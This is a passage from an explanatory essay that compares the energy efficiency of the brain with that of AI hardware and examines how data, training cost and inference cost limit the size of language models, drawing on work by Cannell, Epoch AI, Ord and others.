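The comparison fails because physics determines the work needed to pull a cart, but the number of operations needed for a task such as sorting a list depends on the method. Stiefel and Coggan could still be right that human intelligence has no shortcut, but they assume this without showing it. They also rule out in advance that clever algorithms could be truly intelligent, which makes their claim hard to test.

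Applied to arithmetic, their method would give an equally strange answer in the GPU's favor. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses about 200 joules of brain energy, while Sandberg's GPU uses 0.04 nanojoules. By that measure the GPU is five trillion times more efficient than the brain. Both comparisons mostly show that making one kind of machine imitate another wastes energy.

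Stiefel and Coggan also concede that a machine that left out the precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, though they say this would not solve the problem. The saving would reduce the power needed to surpass one person to about 80 percent of American generating capacity. Correcting the mistake in f would reduce it further, to about 20 percent, which is still enormous for one machine but no longer impossible.

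In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a more careful version of the objection that doesn't depend on counting operations. Engineers design digital computers so that the same program runs on different materials. She argues that this flexibility is inherently inefficient, and that brains evolved to exploit the particular chemistry of living cells. Copying what brains do in silicon may be possible in principle but require too many resources in practice. She therefore expects no human-like AGI without a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing hardware.

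This plausibly explains why brains use so little energy. It applies most strongly to a machine that has to match the brain's robustness, adaptability and efficiency at once. A company that only wants useful work from a machine may accept a much less efficient one, so Sandberg's reply still counts against her argument.

### The Landauer limit and the efficiency of the brain

Physics does set a minimum energy for one kind of computing step. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

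kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts could pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. But Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that such a computer needs a supply of blank memory, and that a fair account has to include the energy needed to prepare it. They describe limits on the Landauer scale as reference points far beyond current hardware. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum for a single bit, although each operation handles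 many bits. The Landauer limit is therefore not the reason Dettmers expects GPUs to stop improving within two years.

Researchers disagree about how close the brain is to its own limits. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that it is near the physical limit for its kind of computation. The brain has to erase information, keep its signals reliable, and send them over a distance, which together take more energy than the Landauer limit suggests. For example, the chance that heat flips a stored bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of 40 kT, about 58 times higher, reduces the chance to about 4 in a billion billion.

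A critic writing as DaemonicSigil replied that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limits on computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. The energy a signal loses travelling along an axon is therefore specific to axons, and another design might lose less. A high energy barrier also doesn't have to waste energy, because a machine could in principle recover the energy it used to raise the barrier.

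Sandberg's essay contains support for both sides. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information. With 10^11 spikes a second, a brain at the Landauer limit would need only about 3 × 10^-10 watts, about 11 orders of magnitude less than it uses. But simulating every synapse in detail, which Sandberg also considers, would take 1.2 million operations a second per synapse. A synapse's share of the brain's power is enough for only about 17 times that many bit erasures. Sandberg uses too low a value for the Landauer limit, and the correct value reduces 17 to about 7. Since a single operation can erase several bits, even an ideal digital computer might need more energy to simulate a synapse than the synapse itself uses.

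So the brain can be 11 orders of magnitude from the limit or almost at it, depending on what counts as its computation. Cannell uses "limit" to mean the best that a practical machine of the brain's general type could do, while his critic uses it to mean the least energy that physics allows any machine to use, so both could be right. Cannell expects machines to meet a series of barriers, the first of which will stop conventional GPUs. He expects "neuromorphic" chips, which, like the brain, put memory and arithmetic in the same place, to get further. He thinks only exotic designs, such as reversible or quantum computers, could go beyond those chips.

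In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell uses the argument to dispute that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within hours or days. If brains already get nearly as much thinking from each watt as practical hardware can, a far more intelligent machine would need far more power, and power stations take longer than a few days to build.

He also thinks that GPUs are a poor way to run a network the size of a brain. He estimates that one GPU performs about as many operations a second as a brain but has only a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth, so it would take about 1,000 GPUs just to hold the network. These could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, each thinking about something different, because a GPU can use each parameter it reads from memory for all the copies. They could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because each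 new thought would have to wait for the GPUs to read the parameters from memory.

Cannell argues that although a machine can use far more power than a brain, it still has to compete with human workers on price. A brain's 20 watts would cost about $18 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power for the same work would cost about $18,000 a year in electricity, which is less than many salaries. One that needed 10,000 times as much would cost about $175,000, and few employers would choose it over a person unless it did the work much better.

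## The view that experience and cost matter more than size

Jacob Cannell argued in an online discussion that the human brain is already too big for the amount of data a lifetime supplies. He was replying to a suggestion that brains could keep getting bigger if they did not have to pass through the birth canal. He added that whales and elephants, which face few natural limits on size, have neuron and synapse counts of the same order of magnitude as ours. If he is right, the skull and hips were not the main limit on brain size, and a machine gains little merely from being free of that limit.

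The animals are weak evidence, because the need for food or a slow childhood could have kept their brains from getting bigger even if their skulls did not. Cannell relies more on a theory of what makes a brain or a network capable.

### Cannell's model

Cannell proposed in 2022 that capability depends on the total computation a brain or network performs while it learns:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations per second and T is the training time in seconds. For most animals, he takes T to be the time they take to mature. A honey bee has about a billion synapses and matures in about a million seconds. He assumes each synapse performs 100 operations a second, so the bee's P is 10^9 × 100 × 10^6, or 10^17. For a person, he counts training up to about age 30 and gets 10^25.

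A bigger brain has a higher P, because every added synapse performs more operations. But the formula assumes that storage capacity is roughly in proportion to the data. Cannell infers that a bigger brain without more experience would add little, because a brain that could store far more than its owner ever experiences would be doing extra work for that small gain. Time can matter more than size. By his estimates, a raven has less than twice as many synapses as a cat but takes about five times as long to mature, which makes its P about ten times higher.

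He explains our lead over chimpanzees in a similar way. Human brains are about three times as large and train for longer, but he thinks the main change was language. It lets each person learn from the condensed experience of earlier generations, whereas a chimpanzee learns mostly from its own life.

Cannell ranked eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks by P, and thought the order matched their capabilities well. These are some of his estimates:

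| System | Training operations (P) | Storage capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^5 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^11 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 |

Cannell's ranking is a poor test of whether training matters more than size. Sorting his eight biological entries by storage capacity instead of P gives the same order. The artificial networks separate the two measures better, since GPT-3 has a higher P than a raven but less capacity. But there is no common test for a raven and a language model, and Cannell relied on what an imagined committee of experts would say. The order by P also conflicts with his own judgment in one case. A network that plays the video game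 Minecraft has a higher P than the raven, but he thought its intelligence was between a cat's and a raven's. He first wrote that the network played as well as expert humans, then withdrew the claim when a critic objected.

The long-finned pilot whale is harder for him to explain. It has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with 15 billion in ours, and he accepts that it may have more synapses than we do. He answers that it matures about 50 percent faster and that the open ocean offers less to learn from. But with 2.5 times as many neurons and half the time, the whale would still get slightly more training than a person, if each of its neurons does as much work as one of ours. So P does not explain why the whale falls short of us, and his answer depends on the quality of its experience, which the formula leaves out.

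Recent networks have passed Cannell's figure for humans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times that figure. Grok 4 still could not do everything an educated person can. Cannell had expected most networks trained on a human scale to fall short because they lacked the right design or training environment, though he gave AGI a 75 percent chance by 2032. His 2023 essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that a brain moves far more data through its memory over a lifetime than GPT-4's training did. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make it hard to say what result would refute his model.

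### Speed instead of size

Cannell expects digital minds to surpass us mainly by running faster. He estimates that GPT-4's training covered more than 100 human lifetimes of experience in about three months, roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could. This speedup applies only to training, because he thinks memory bandwidth limits how fast a large network can run once it is in use.

In his view, a developer can use the same amount of computation to train a huge network on little experience or a small one on a lot. He puts a human lifetime at about 10 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse, would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on one lifetime. A network 100 times smaller could train on 100 lifetimes with the same computation.

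The two would not be equally good at everything. Cannell says that GPT-4 knows far more than any person but seems much worse than a human expert at reasoning about new problems. If this is partly because the brain is larger, size may provide something that extra training data does not.

One critic objected that a single human would easily beat a large group of sped-up chimpanzees at science, so a brain three times larger than ours might likewise beat a large group of sped-up humans. Cannell replied that more scale would bring new skills, but not another change as important as language. He gave no strong reason to think that language was the last such change to come from scale, so the critic may be right.

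Another commenter, habryka, objected that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Cannell answered that one large power station could run about a million GPUs, but Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold to make them, and the data center would cost over $100 billion. By his count, the largest official supercomputer in 2023 had about 30,000 GPUs. If Huang is right that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 newer chips, clusters have become much larger since then. That suggests the supply of GPUs was not a fixed limit.

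### Whether tight limits produce better thinking

A November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong went further than Cannell and argued that limits on size may have made humans smarter. Its author equates intelligence with abstraction, the ability to find general patterns behind particular cases. An abstraction compresses information by keeping the pattern and dropping most of the detail. Good abstractions are hard to find, so an animal whose brain has room to grow can more easily add patterns of the kind it already has. An animal with a fixed brain size has to find better patterns when its surroundings change.

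According to the post, our ancestors were in the second position because their hips limited the size of their heads. Language models are in the first, and growing them is "the elephant way, not the human way". They may therefore remain shallower than people, good at combining known rules but poor at inventing new ones. The author thought a strict legal limit on training could change this by forcing developers to look for better abstractions, and the result might be dangerous. If so, the cap on training runs that Hoel wants could backfire.

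The author called the argument "not very well researched" and the part about hips a "just so story". Squirrel monkeys are a problem for that part, because their newborns have a tighter fit in the birth canal than ours, yet they are not known to think abstractly.

Another objection is that training already forces artificial networks to compress. Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, it can store about 1.1 trillion bits, while its training text contained about 14 trillion, using Cannell's figure of 10 bits per token. The network could not have memorised more than a small part of the text, so it had to find regularities. Many developers also add a penalty for large parameter values, which discourages a network from using complicated patterns where simple ones would do.

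Running costs add to this pressure, because each parameter makes every token more expensive. The post's author acknowledges such pressures but calls them costs rather than hard constraints. A hard constraint could force more compression than a cost that a rich company can afford. But this is a difference of degree, and the post gives no evidence that the stronger pressure produces deeper abstractions.

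### The size that pays

Costs can also keep networks small even when there is no known limit on their size. A developer who wants to make money should enlarge a network only until the extra benefit equals the extra cost. Suppose the first trillion parameters bring in 5 billion dollars a year, each further trillion brings in half as much as the last, and each trillion costs 1 billion dollars a year. The third trillion brings in 1.25 billion and the fourth only 625 million, so the developer stops at three. If the cost falls by half, the fourth trillion becomes worth adding but the fifth does not, so the network grows by only a third.

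Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, worked out a fuller version for a company that sells the output of a language model. Its profit is

t × (ωf(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt)/E.

Here n is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, t the number of tokens sold, and E the number of operations a dollar buys. The first bracket is the price of a token, which rises with the model's quality q and falls as the company sells more. The function f describes how much buyers value quality, and ω and δ are constants. The rest is the cost of training the model (6nd operations) and running it (2nt operations). Increasing n or d improves quality by less and less, so beyond some size a larger model reduces profit.

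The best model size grows almost in proportion to E when data is plentiful, so cheaper computing leads to larger models. If the company has a fixed stock of data, the best size depends on that stock, and cheaper computing does not raise it. Spending on training is then proportional to the square of the amount of data and inversely proportional to E. The company should spend about four times as much if its data doubles, and half as much if chips become twice as efficient.

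Under their standard assumption about demand, Hao and Merrill find that companies now spend more on training than is justified. The spending makes sense in their model only if data is not the limit and customers value each improvement in quality almost as much as the last. Companies either expect that kind of demand or are spending too much.

The economic model is a simplification, since its company has no competitors and gets its data free. It also assumes that size and data are useful only when they grow together, but developers often train small models on extra data. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is close to the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes developers deliberately going far beyond this ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Experiments in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) showed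 quality still improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. A company that expects many users therefore has a reason to train a small model for longer, even if training a larger one to the same quality would cost less.

This helps explain why the largest models stopped growing for a time. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor, GPT-4o, only about 200 billion (*Frontier language models have become much smaller*, 2024). He inferred the second figure from the model's price and speed, and said it could be wrong by a factor of two. He thought the main causes of the shrinking included the surge in users after GPT-4 and the use of large models to train small ones, and he did not expect it to continue. He calculated that chips of the time could already run a model with 100 trillion parameters, but at about $3,000 per million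 tokens it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

According to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026), the research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had risen only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the previous two years. Omdia's figure is uncertain because companies keep most model sizes secret. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms also contributed to progress. Still, models became much more capable while their size hardly changed, which is better evidence for Cannell's view than his ranking of animals.

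### Evidence that could decide between the views

The three views disagree partly about whether costs stop networks from improving or only make improvement more expensive. Dettmers's view would gain support if the amount of computing a dollar buys, at the same numerical precision, stopped rising and if spending ten times as much no longer produced a noticeably better network. Continued gains from higher spending would suggest that costs only make improvement more expensive. That result would fit both Hoel's view and the economic one, so it could not be used to choose between them.

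Cheaper chips would help to show which limit networks reach first. If the largest networks grew roughly in proportion as chip prices fell, the cost of computing must have been limiting their size, and machines would have the room to grow that Hoel and Bostrom expect. If networks stayed the same size, the limit would more likely be data or customers' willingness to pay.

It is also unclear whether data can grow with size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for the part of a network's error that remains after unlimited training on a fixed stock of D distinct tokens:

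a/N^α + cN^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters and the other letters are positive constants. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, which falls as the network grows. The second is the error from fitting chance patterns in the data, which rises. Their sum is lowest at some finite size, which only more data can increase. Developers hope to supply that data by having models generate it. If larger networks keep improving on such data, the supply of human text will not limit them. If the best size does not increase, Cannell's emphasis on experience will look right.

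The remaining disagreement is about whether making a network larger still makes it more capable. Developers could test this by training a large network and a small one with the same amount of computing, so that the small one trains for longer, and then giving both the same amount to work on hard problems. Erdil expects the larger network to outperform the smaller one as both get more computing for the problems, because the smaller one may lose track of long arguments or miss complex patterns. That result would support Hoel. If the smaller network did as well however hard the problems became, a larger network would have little advantage over a better-trained one.

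## Running cost: maintenance energy and the price of inference

Most of the human brain's energy is used to keep its cells alive and ready to fire, and only a small part is used for signalling. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) worked out the energy budget of the neocortex, the folded outer layer that uses about 44 percent of the brain's energy. He scaled up an existing analysis of rat neurons to account for the longer fibres and more numerous synapses of human neurons, then compared the result with how much glucose the human cortex consumes.

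A neuron has a voltage across its membrane even when it is silent. This resting potential leaks away unless the cell keeps pumping ions back, and the same is true of glia, the cells that support neurons. An electrical pulse, or spike, further upsets the balance of ions in the neuron that fires and in the neurons that receive the signal.

| Use of energy in human neocortex | Share |
|---|---|
| Resting potentials of neurons | 28% |
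| Resting potentials of glia | 10% |
| Restoring the ion balance after spikes | 13% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter, the chemical that crosses a synapse | under 1% each |
| Other cell upkeep, such as moving materials along fibres | about 48% |

Signaling therefore uses about 14 percent of the cortex's energy. The other 86 percent is maintenance energy, which the cortex needs whether or not its neurons are signaling. The brain's total consumption falls during sleep but otherwise hardly changes with mental activity.

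One spike uses about as much energy as a neuron uses in three seconds at rest. Lennie calculates that the energy left for signals allows the cortex an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one every six seconds. A strongly active neuron may fire 10 times in a fifth of a second. If all the others stayed silent, one neuron in 312 could fire at that rate. When Lennie set the most uncertain values to favor a higher average, it rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 53. The usual summary, that about 1 percent of neurons can be strongly active at once, lies between these figures. Single regions can exceed it for a while. In visual cortex responding to a flickering pattern, Lennie puts the active share between one neuron in 25 and one in 63. These percentages are rough, because his data are more than 20 years old and later work divides the energy budget differently.

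Every neuron added to a brain needs energy for maintenance. If the cortex had a sixth more neurons but the same energy supply, maintenance at the usual rate per neuron would leave no energy for spikes. A larger brain therefore needs either more food or tissue that uses less energy. A spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, yet human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram. Lennie infers that a much smaller share of neurons is active at once in human cortex than in rat cortex.

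### Arithmetic and memory in inference

A trained network needs no comparable upkeep. Its owner can leave the parameters on a disk for a year without power and then run the network again, unchanged. Most of the cost comes from using it, so inference is only a loose counterpart to the upkeep of living tissue. A closer counterpart is the money spent on chips, which lose value even when idle.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the cost of running Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, processing each token takes 64 billion FLOP, plus some more for the attention layers.

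The chips also have to read the parameters from memory. At four bits each, a trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. To avoid recalculating the attention layers' intermediate results for earlier tokens, the chips store those results and read them back for every new token. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, the stored results take up about 280 megabytes.

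Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chips can process a user's question, while memory bandwidth limits how fast they can write the answer. The chips can process all the tokens of a question together, so they read the parameters once for thousands of tokens. They have to write the answer one token at a time and read the parameters again for each one, which leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle.

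### Batching

Companies reduce this waste by batching, which means running many users' requests through the network together. The chips read a parameter once and apply it to every request in the batch. They can also work on the next group's questions while memory is busy with the current group's answers. In Epoch AI's simplified model, where each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the time to serve everyone in the batch is the larger of

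1.5B milliseconds and (869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

The term 1.5B is the time for arithmetic. The 869 is the time to read the parameters about 1,000 times, and is the same for any number of users. The 0.5B is the time to read the users' stored contexts.

The batch takes about 919 milliseconds with 100 users and about 1,305 with 870, so nearly nine times as many people get their answers in only 42 percent more time. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and doubling the batch would double everyone's wait without producing more tokens per second.

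Real systems fall short of this model. Epoch AI compared it with 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. Other techniques recover some of the lost performance, such as speculative decoding, in which a small network predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. With these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that one rack could produce about 400,000 tokens a second.

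A brain can't do anything like batching. Its synapses serve one body, and a second person needs a second set of synapses and another 20 watts. A company can spread the cost of reading a trillion parameters over hundreds of customers, so a network can grow to a size that would be extremely expensive for one person to use alone.

The saving is smaller when each user has a lot of stored context, because users share parameters but not contexts. If users send 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, batching more than about 130 users brings no further gain. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. AI agents often work with contexts that long. An agent with a large private memory is more like a brain in this respect, because reading that memory serves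 only one user.

### Energy per token

Suppose a network has 49 billion active parameters, about half as many again as Kimi K2.6, and runs on H100 chips. Each token needs 98 billion FLOP, and a 700-watt H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each. If the chips spent all their time on useful arithmetic, the energy per token would be

2 × (49 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^-13) ≈ 0.07 joules.

Chips often do less than 10 percent of the arithmetic they are capable of when they run models for users, according to the Together AI summary of Fu's argument. At 10 percent, a token takes 0.7 joules.

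Without batching, each token takes much more energy. At two bytes each, the network's 49 billion parameters take up 98 gigabytes, which the chips have to read for every token. An H100 reads about three terabytes a second, so this takes a thirtieth of a second of chip time, or about 23 joules at the full power of 700 watts. The chip would use only 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity, so it would probably draw somewhat less than full power, which makes 23 joules a high estimate. But if the network also has inactive parameters, it would need chips to hold them, which would add to the energy.

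A person speaks about 100 to 300 words a minute. If a token is three quarters of a word, a 20-watt brain uses 3 to 9 joules per token.

| System | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| Network, chips fully used | 0.07 |
| Network, chips 10 percent used | 0.7 |
| Network serving one user | 23 |
| Person speaking | 3 to 9 |

By this measure, the network uses a fraction of the brain's energy when it serves many people, but several times as much when it serves only one. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server, which might double the network's energy without changing that pattern. The pattern also holds under the faster estimate of human thinking in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, 10 words a second, which gives 1.5 joules per token.

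Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, made the same kind of comparison using public measurements of language models. He counted two tokens per word, which puts a speaking brain at 2 to 6 joules per token. Models running on the Nvidia A10, a chip already a generation old, used about the same amount or less. But he included any model that scored at least as well as "ChatGPT-2", presumably GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. The low energy use of a small model that writes poor answers is little evidence of how much energy good answers need.

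One of Olin-Ammentorp's own objections is that thought may not depend on language, which would make words a poor measure of what a brain does. He therefore also compares energy per synaptic operation, and estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion operations per second per watt, more than most AI chips. This estimate is shaky because he gives the brain 500 billion synapses, but the result requires 500 trillion. With the more usual figure of 100 trillion synapses and his average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain performs 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion, so the brain's advantage falls from 14-fold to less than threefold.

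His objection about inputs is stronger. A language model receives text that a person has already written. In his example, a driver notices an odd rumble from one wheel amid traffic, weather and the normal sounds of the car, and turns it into a question. The model's energy per token includes the work of answering that question, but not of noticing the rumble. He also points out that batching works only where many requests arrive at one place. A robot acting on its own surroundings would have no other users to share the parameters with, so its energy use would be closer to the 23-joule case.

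A network also uses far more energy to learn than a brain does. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading model takes about 10^25 operations. On H100s at 20 percent utilisation, this takes about 3.5 × 10^13 joules, nearly 2,000 times what a 20-watt brain uses in 30 years. But this energy is also spread across all the model's users. If the model processes 100 trillion tokens before its owner replaces it, training adds only about 0.35 joules per token.

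Comparing whole tasks would be fairer than comparing single tokens. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, enough for the network to process about 100,000 tokens at 0.7 joules each. If the network can do an hour of a person's work with fewer tokens than that, including those it reads and any reasoning it writes for itself, it uses less energy than the brain. Since a brain cannot work without a body, and the whole body uses about five times as much energy, one could also argue for a limit of 500,000 tokens. The network would use much less energy than a person to write a short essay, but it might not if it were an agent that uses millions of tokens on a programming problem.

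Energy is a small part of what users pay. A million tokens at 0.7 joules each need about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs two cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Moonshot charges $4 for a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that this is close to cost. Most of the money must go to other things, especially the chips. For an animal, the burden of running a brain is the food energy it uses.

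### Smaller models and longer training

Because every active parameter adds to the cost of every token, many developers train a smaller network on more data instead of training a larger one. Whether this saves money overall depends on how much people use the model.

Suppose a network of 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens is exactly as good as one of 50 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The larger has 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio, and the smaller has 100. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations for the larger network and 1.5 × 10^24 for the smaller. After training, though, the smaller one saves 100 billion operations on every token. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, it becomes the cheaper choice once users have processed

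3 × (N_small × D_small − N_large × D_large) / (N_large − N_small)

tokens, which here comes to 3 trillion.

Three trillion tokens is a small number for a popular service. Google recently claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would process 3 trillion in about 42 minutes.

Developers can usefully shrink a model only so far. Each further cut in size requires more additional data than the last, and Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent, however it is trained. A smaller model also loses its advantage if it needs many more tokens to solve the same problem. For example, a model with 50 billion parameters that needs three times as many tokens as one with 100 billion would do 50 percent more arithmetic.

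### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 look like a clear case of running costs limiting model size. GPT-4.5 was very large, so OpenAI charged 15 times as much as for GPT-4o for input tokens and 10 times as much for output tokens, according to notes in *GPT 4.5*. GPT-5, released within months, probably took less computation to train, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

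Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a different main reason. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then adjust the model with post-training, which includes practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Until 2024, most models received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

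OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, data and time than the company had while rivals were winning customers. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). If so, OpenAI had a reason to abandon GPT-4.5 apart from its running cost.

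Epoch AI mentions lower running costs only as a possible further reason, and doubts how much they mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then made a version that was cheaper to run through distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one's output. The case therefore shows that a better training method can substitute for size, but it is weak evidence that running costs limit size, even given GPT-4.5's price. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation again. Huang's claim that Astra trained on 100,000 new chips fits this forecast, but the number of chips doesn't show how long they ran.

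### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of reasoning

Reasoning models are also expensive to run because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of their improvement comes from these longer chains. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a network tries to solve problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely.

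He estimates that the reinforcement learning behind early reasoning models added only about 1 percent to the cost of training. But it let a model make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer, and unlike the cost of training, the cost of the extra tokens recurs with every use.

Ord also thinks that more reinforcement learning cannot replace longer reasoning. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 percent to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 percent to 66 percent, about half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training cost. Once it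 costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that most further gains of this kind will require running costs orders of magnitude higher.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that new abilities often arrive with long chains of reasoning, but argues that these abilities soon become cheaper to use because smaller models learn to match larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer steps, and chips improve. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would then cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

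Its best example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model was more expensive. The saving came from shorter reasoning, so it does not depend on models becoming smaller.

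Epoch AI is also sceptical of Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read the slopes from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and a different training algorithm can more than double the slope. Epoch AI's own estimate has weaknesses too, since distilled models often do better on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, than in ordinary use. Prices for real work may therefore be falling more slowly than prices for a given test score.

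In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gathered what they describe as the largest dataset of the prices of running benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score had fallen very fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, which is close to Ord's point. Their data come partly from Epoch AI, so the study is not fully independent support. An earlier Epoch AI estimate that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year deserves less weight, because Epoch AI now says the estimate left out reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to models trained to do well on the tests.

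The two positions can be reconciled because Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of the newest abilities and Epoch AI with the cost of old ones. A task that costs $50,000 today may cost $500 in two years, but the hardest task a model can do by then may cost $50,000. Someone whose needs stay the same would therefore pay less each year, even if anyone who always wants the best performance would keep paying high prices.

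Part of the rise in cost may also be harmless. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which naturally take more tokens. A month of human work also costs more than an hour. The better test is whether cost grows faster than the amount of work done. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord thinks the cost of agents' tasks may be growing faster than the tasks' length. If that continued, agents would become more expensive relative to people as tasks got longer, and running costs would seriously limit what agents could do.

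### Demand and capacity

Falling prices may not leave room for larger networks if people spend the savings on processing more tokens. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed by Google and other companies was growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year.

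The comparison is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce those tokens are. Much of the growth could come from small models. But capacity may already be short for long contexts. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, while capacity for the longest requests is 500 million. Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at busy hours, which also suggests a shortage.

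Later figures show capacity growing faster, at least for agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved most in memory and in communication with each other, both of which agents need. Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half of the tenfold growth in demand. Demand from some users is rising faster still. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

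Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and move everyday users to smaller ones, while companies keep the largest for work such as programming, where a better answer is worth more. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A company that can build a much larger network may therefore earn less by running it than by using the same chips to serve many users with a smaller one.

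## Electricity supply and heat

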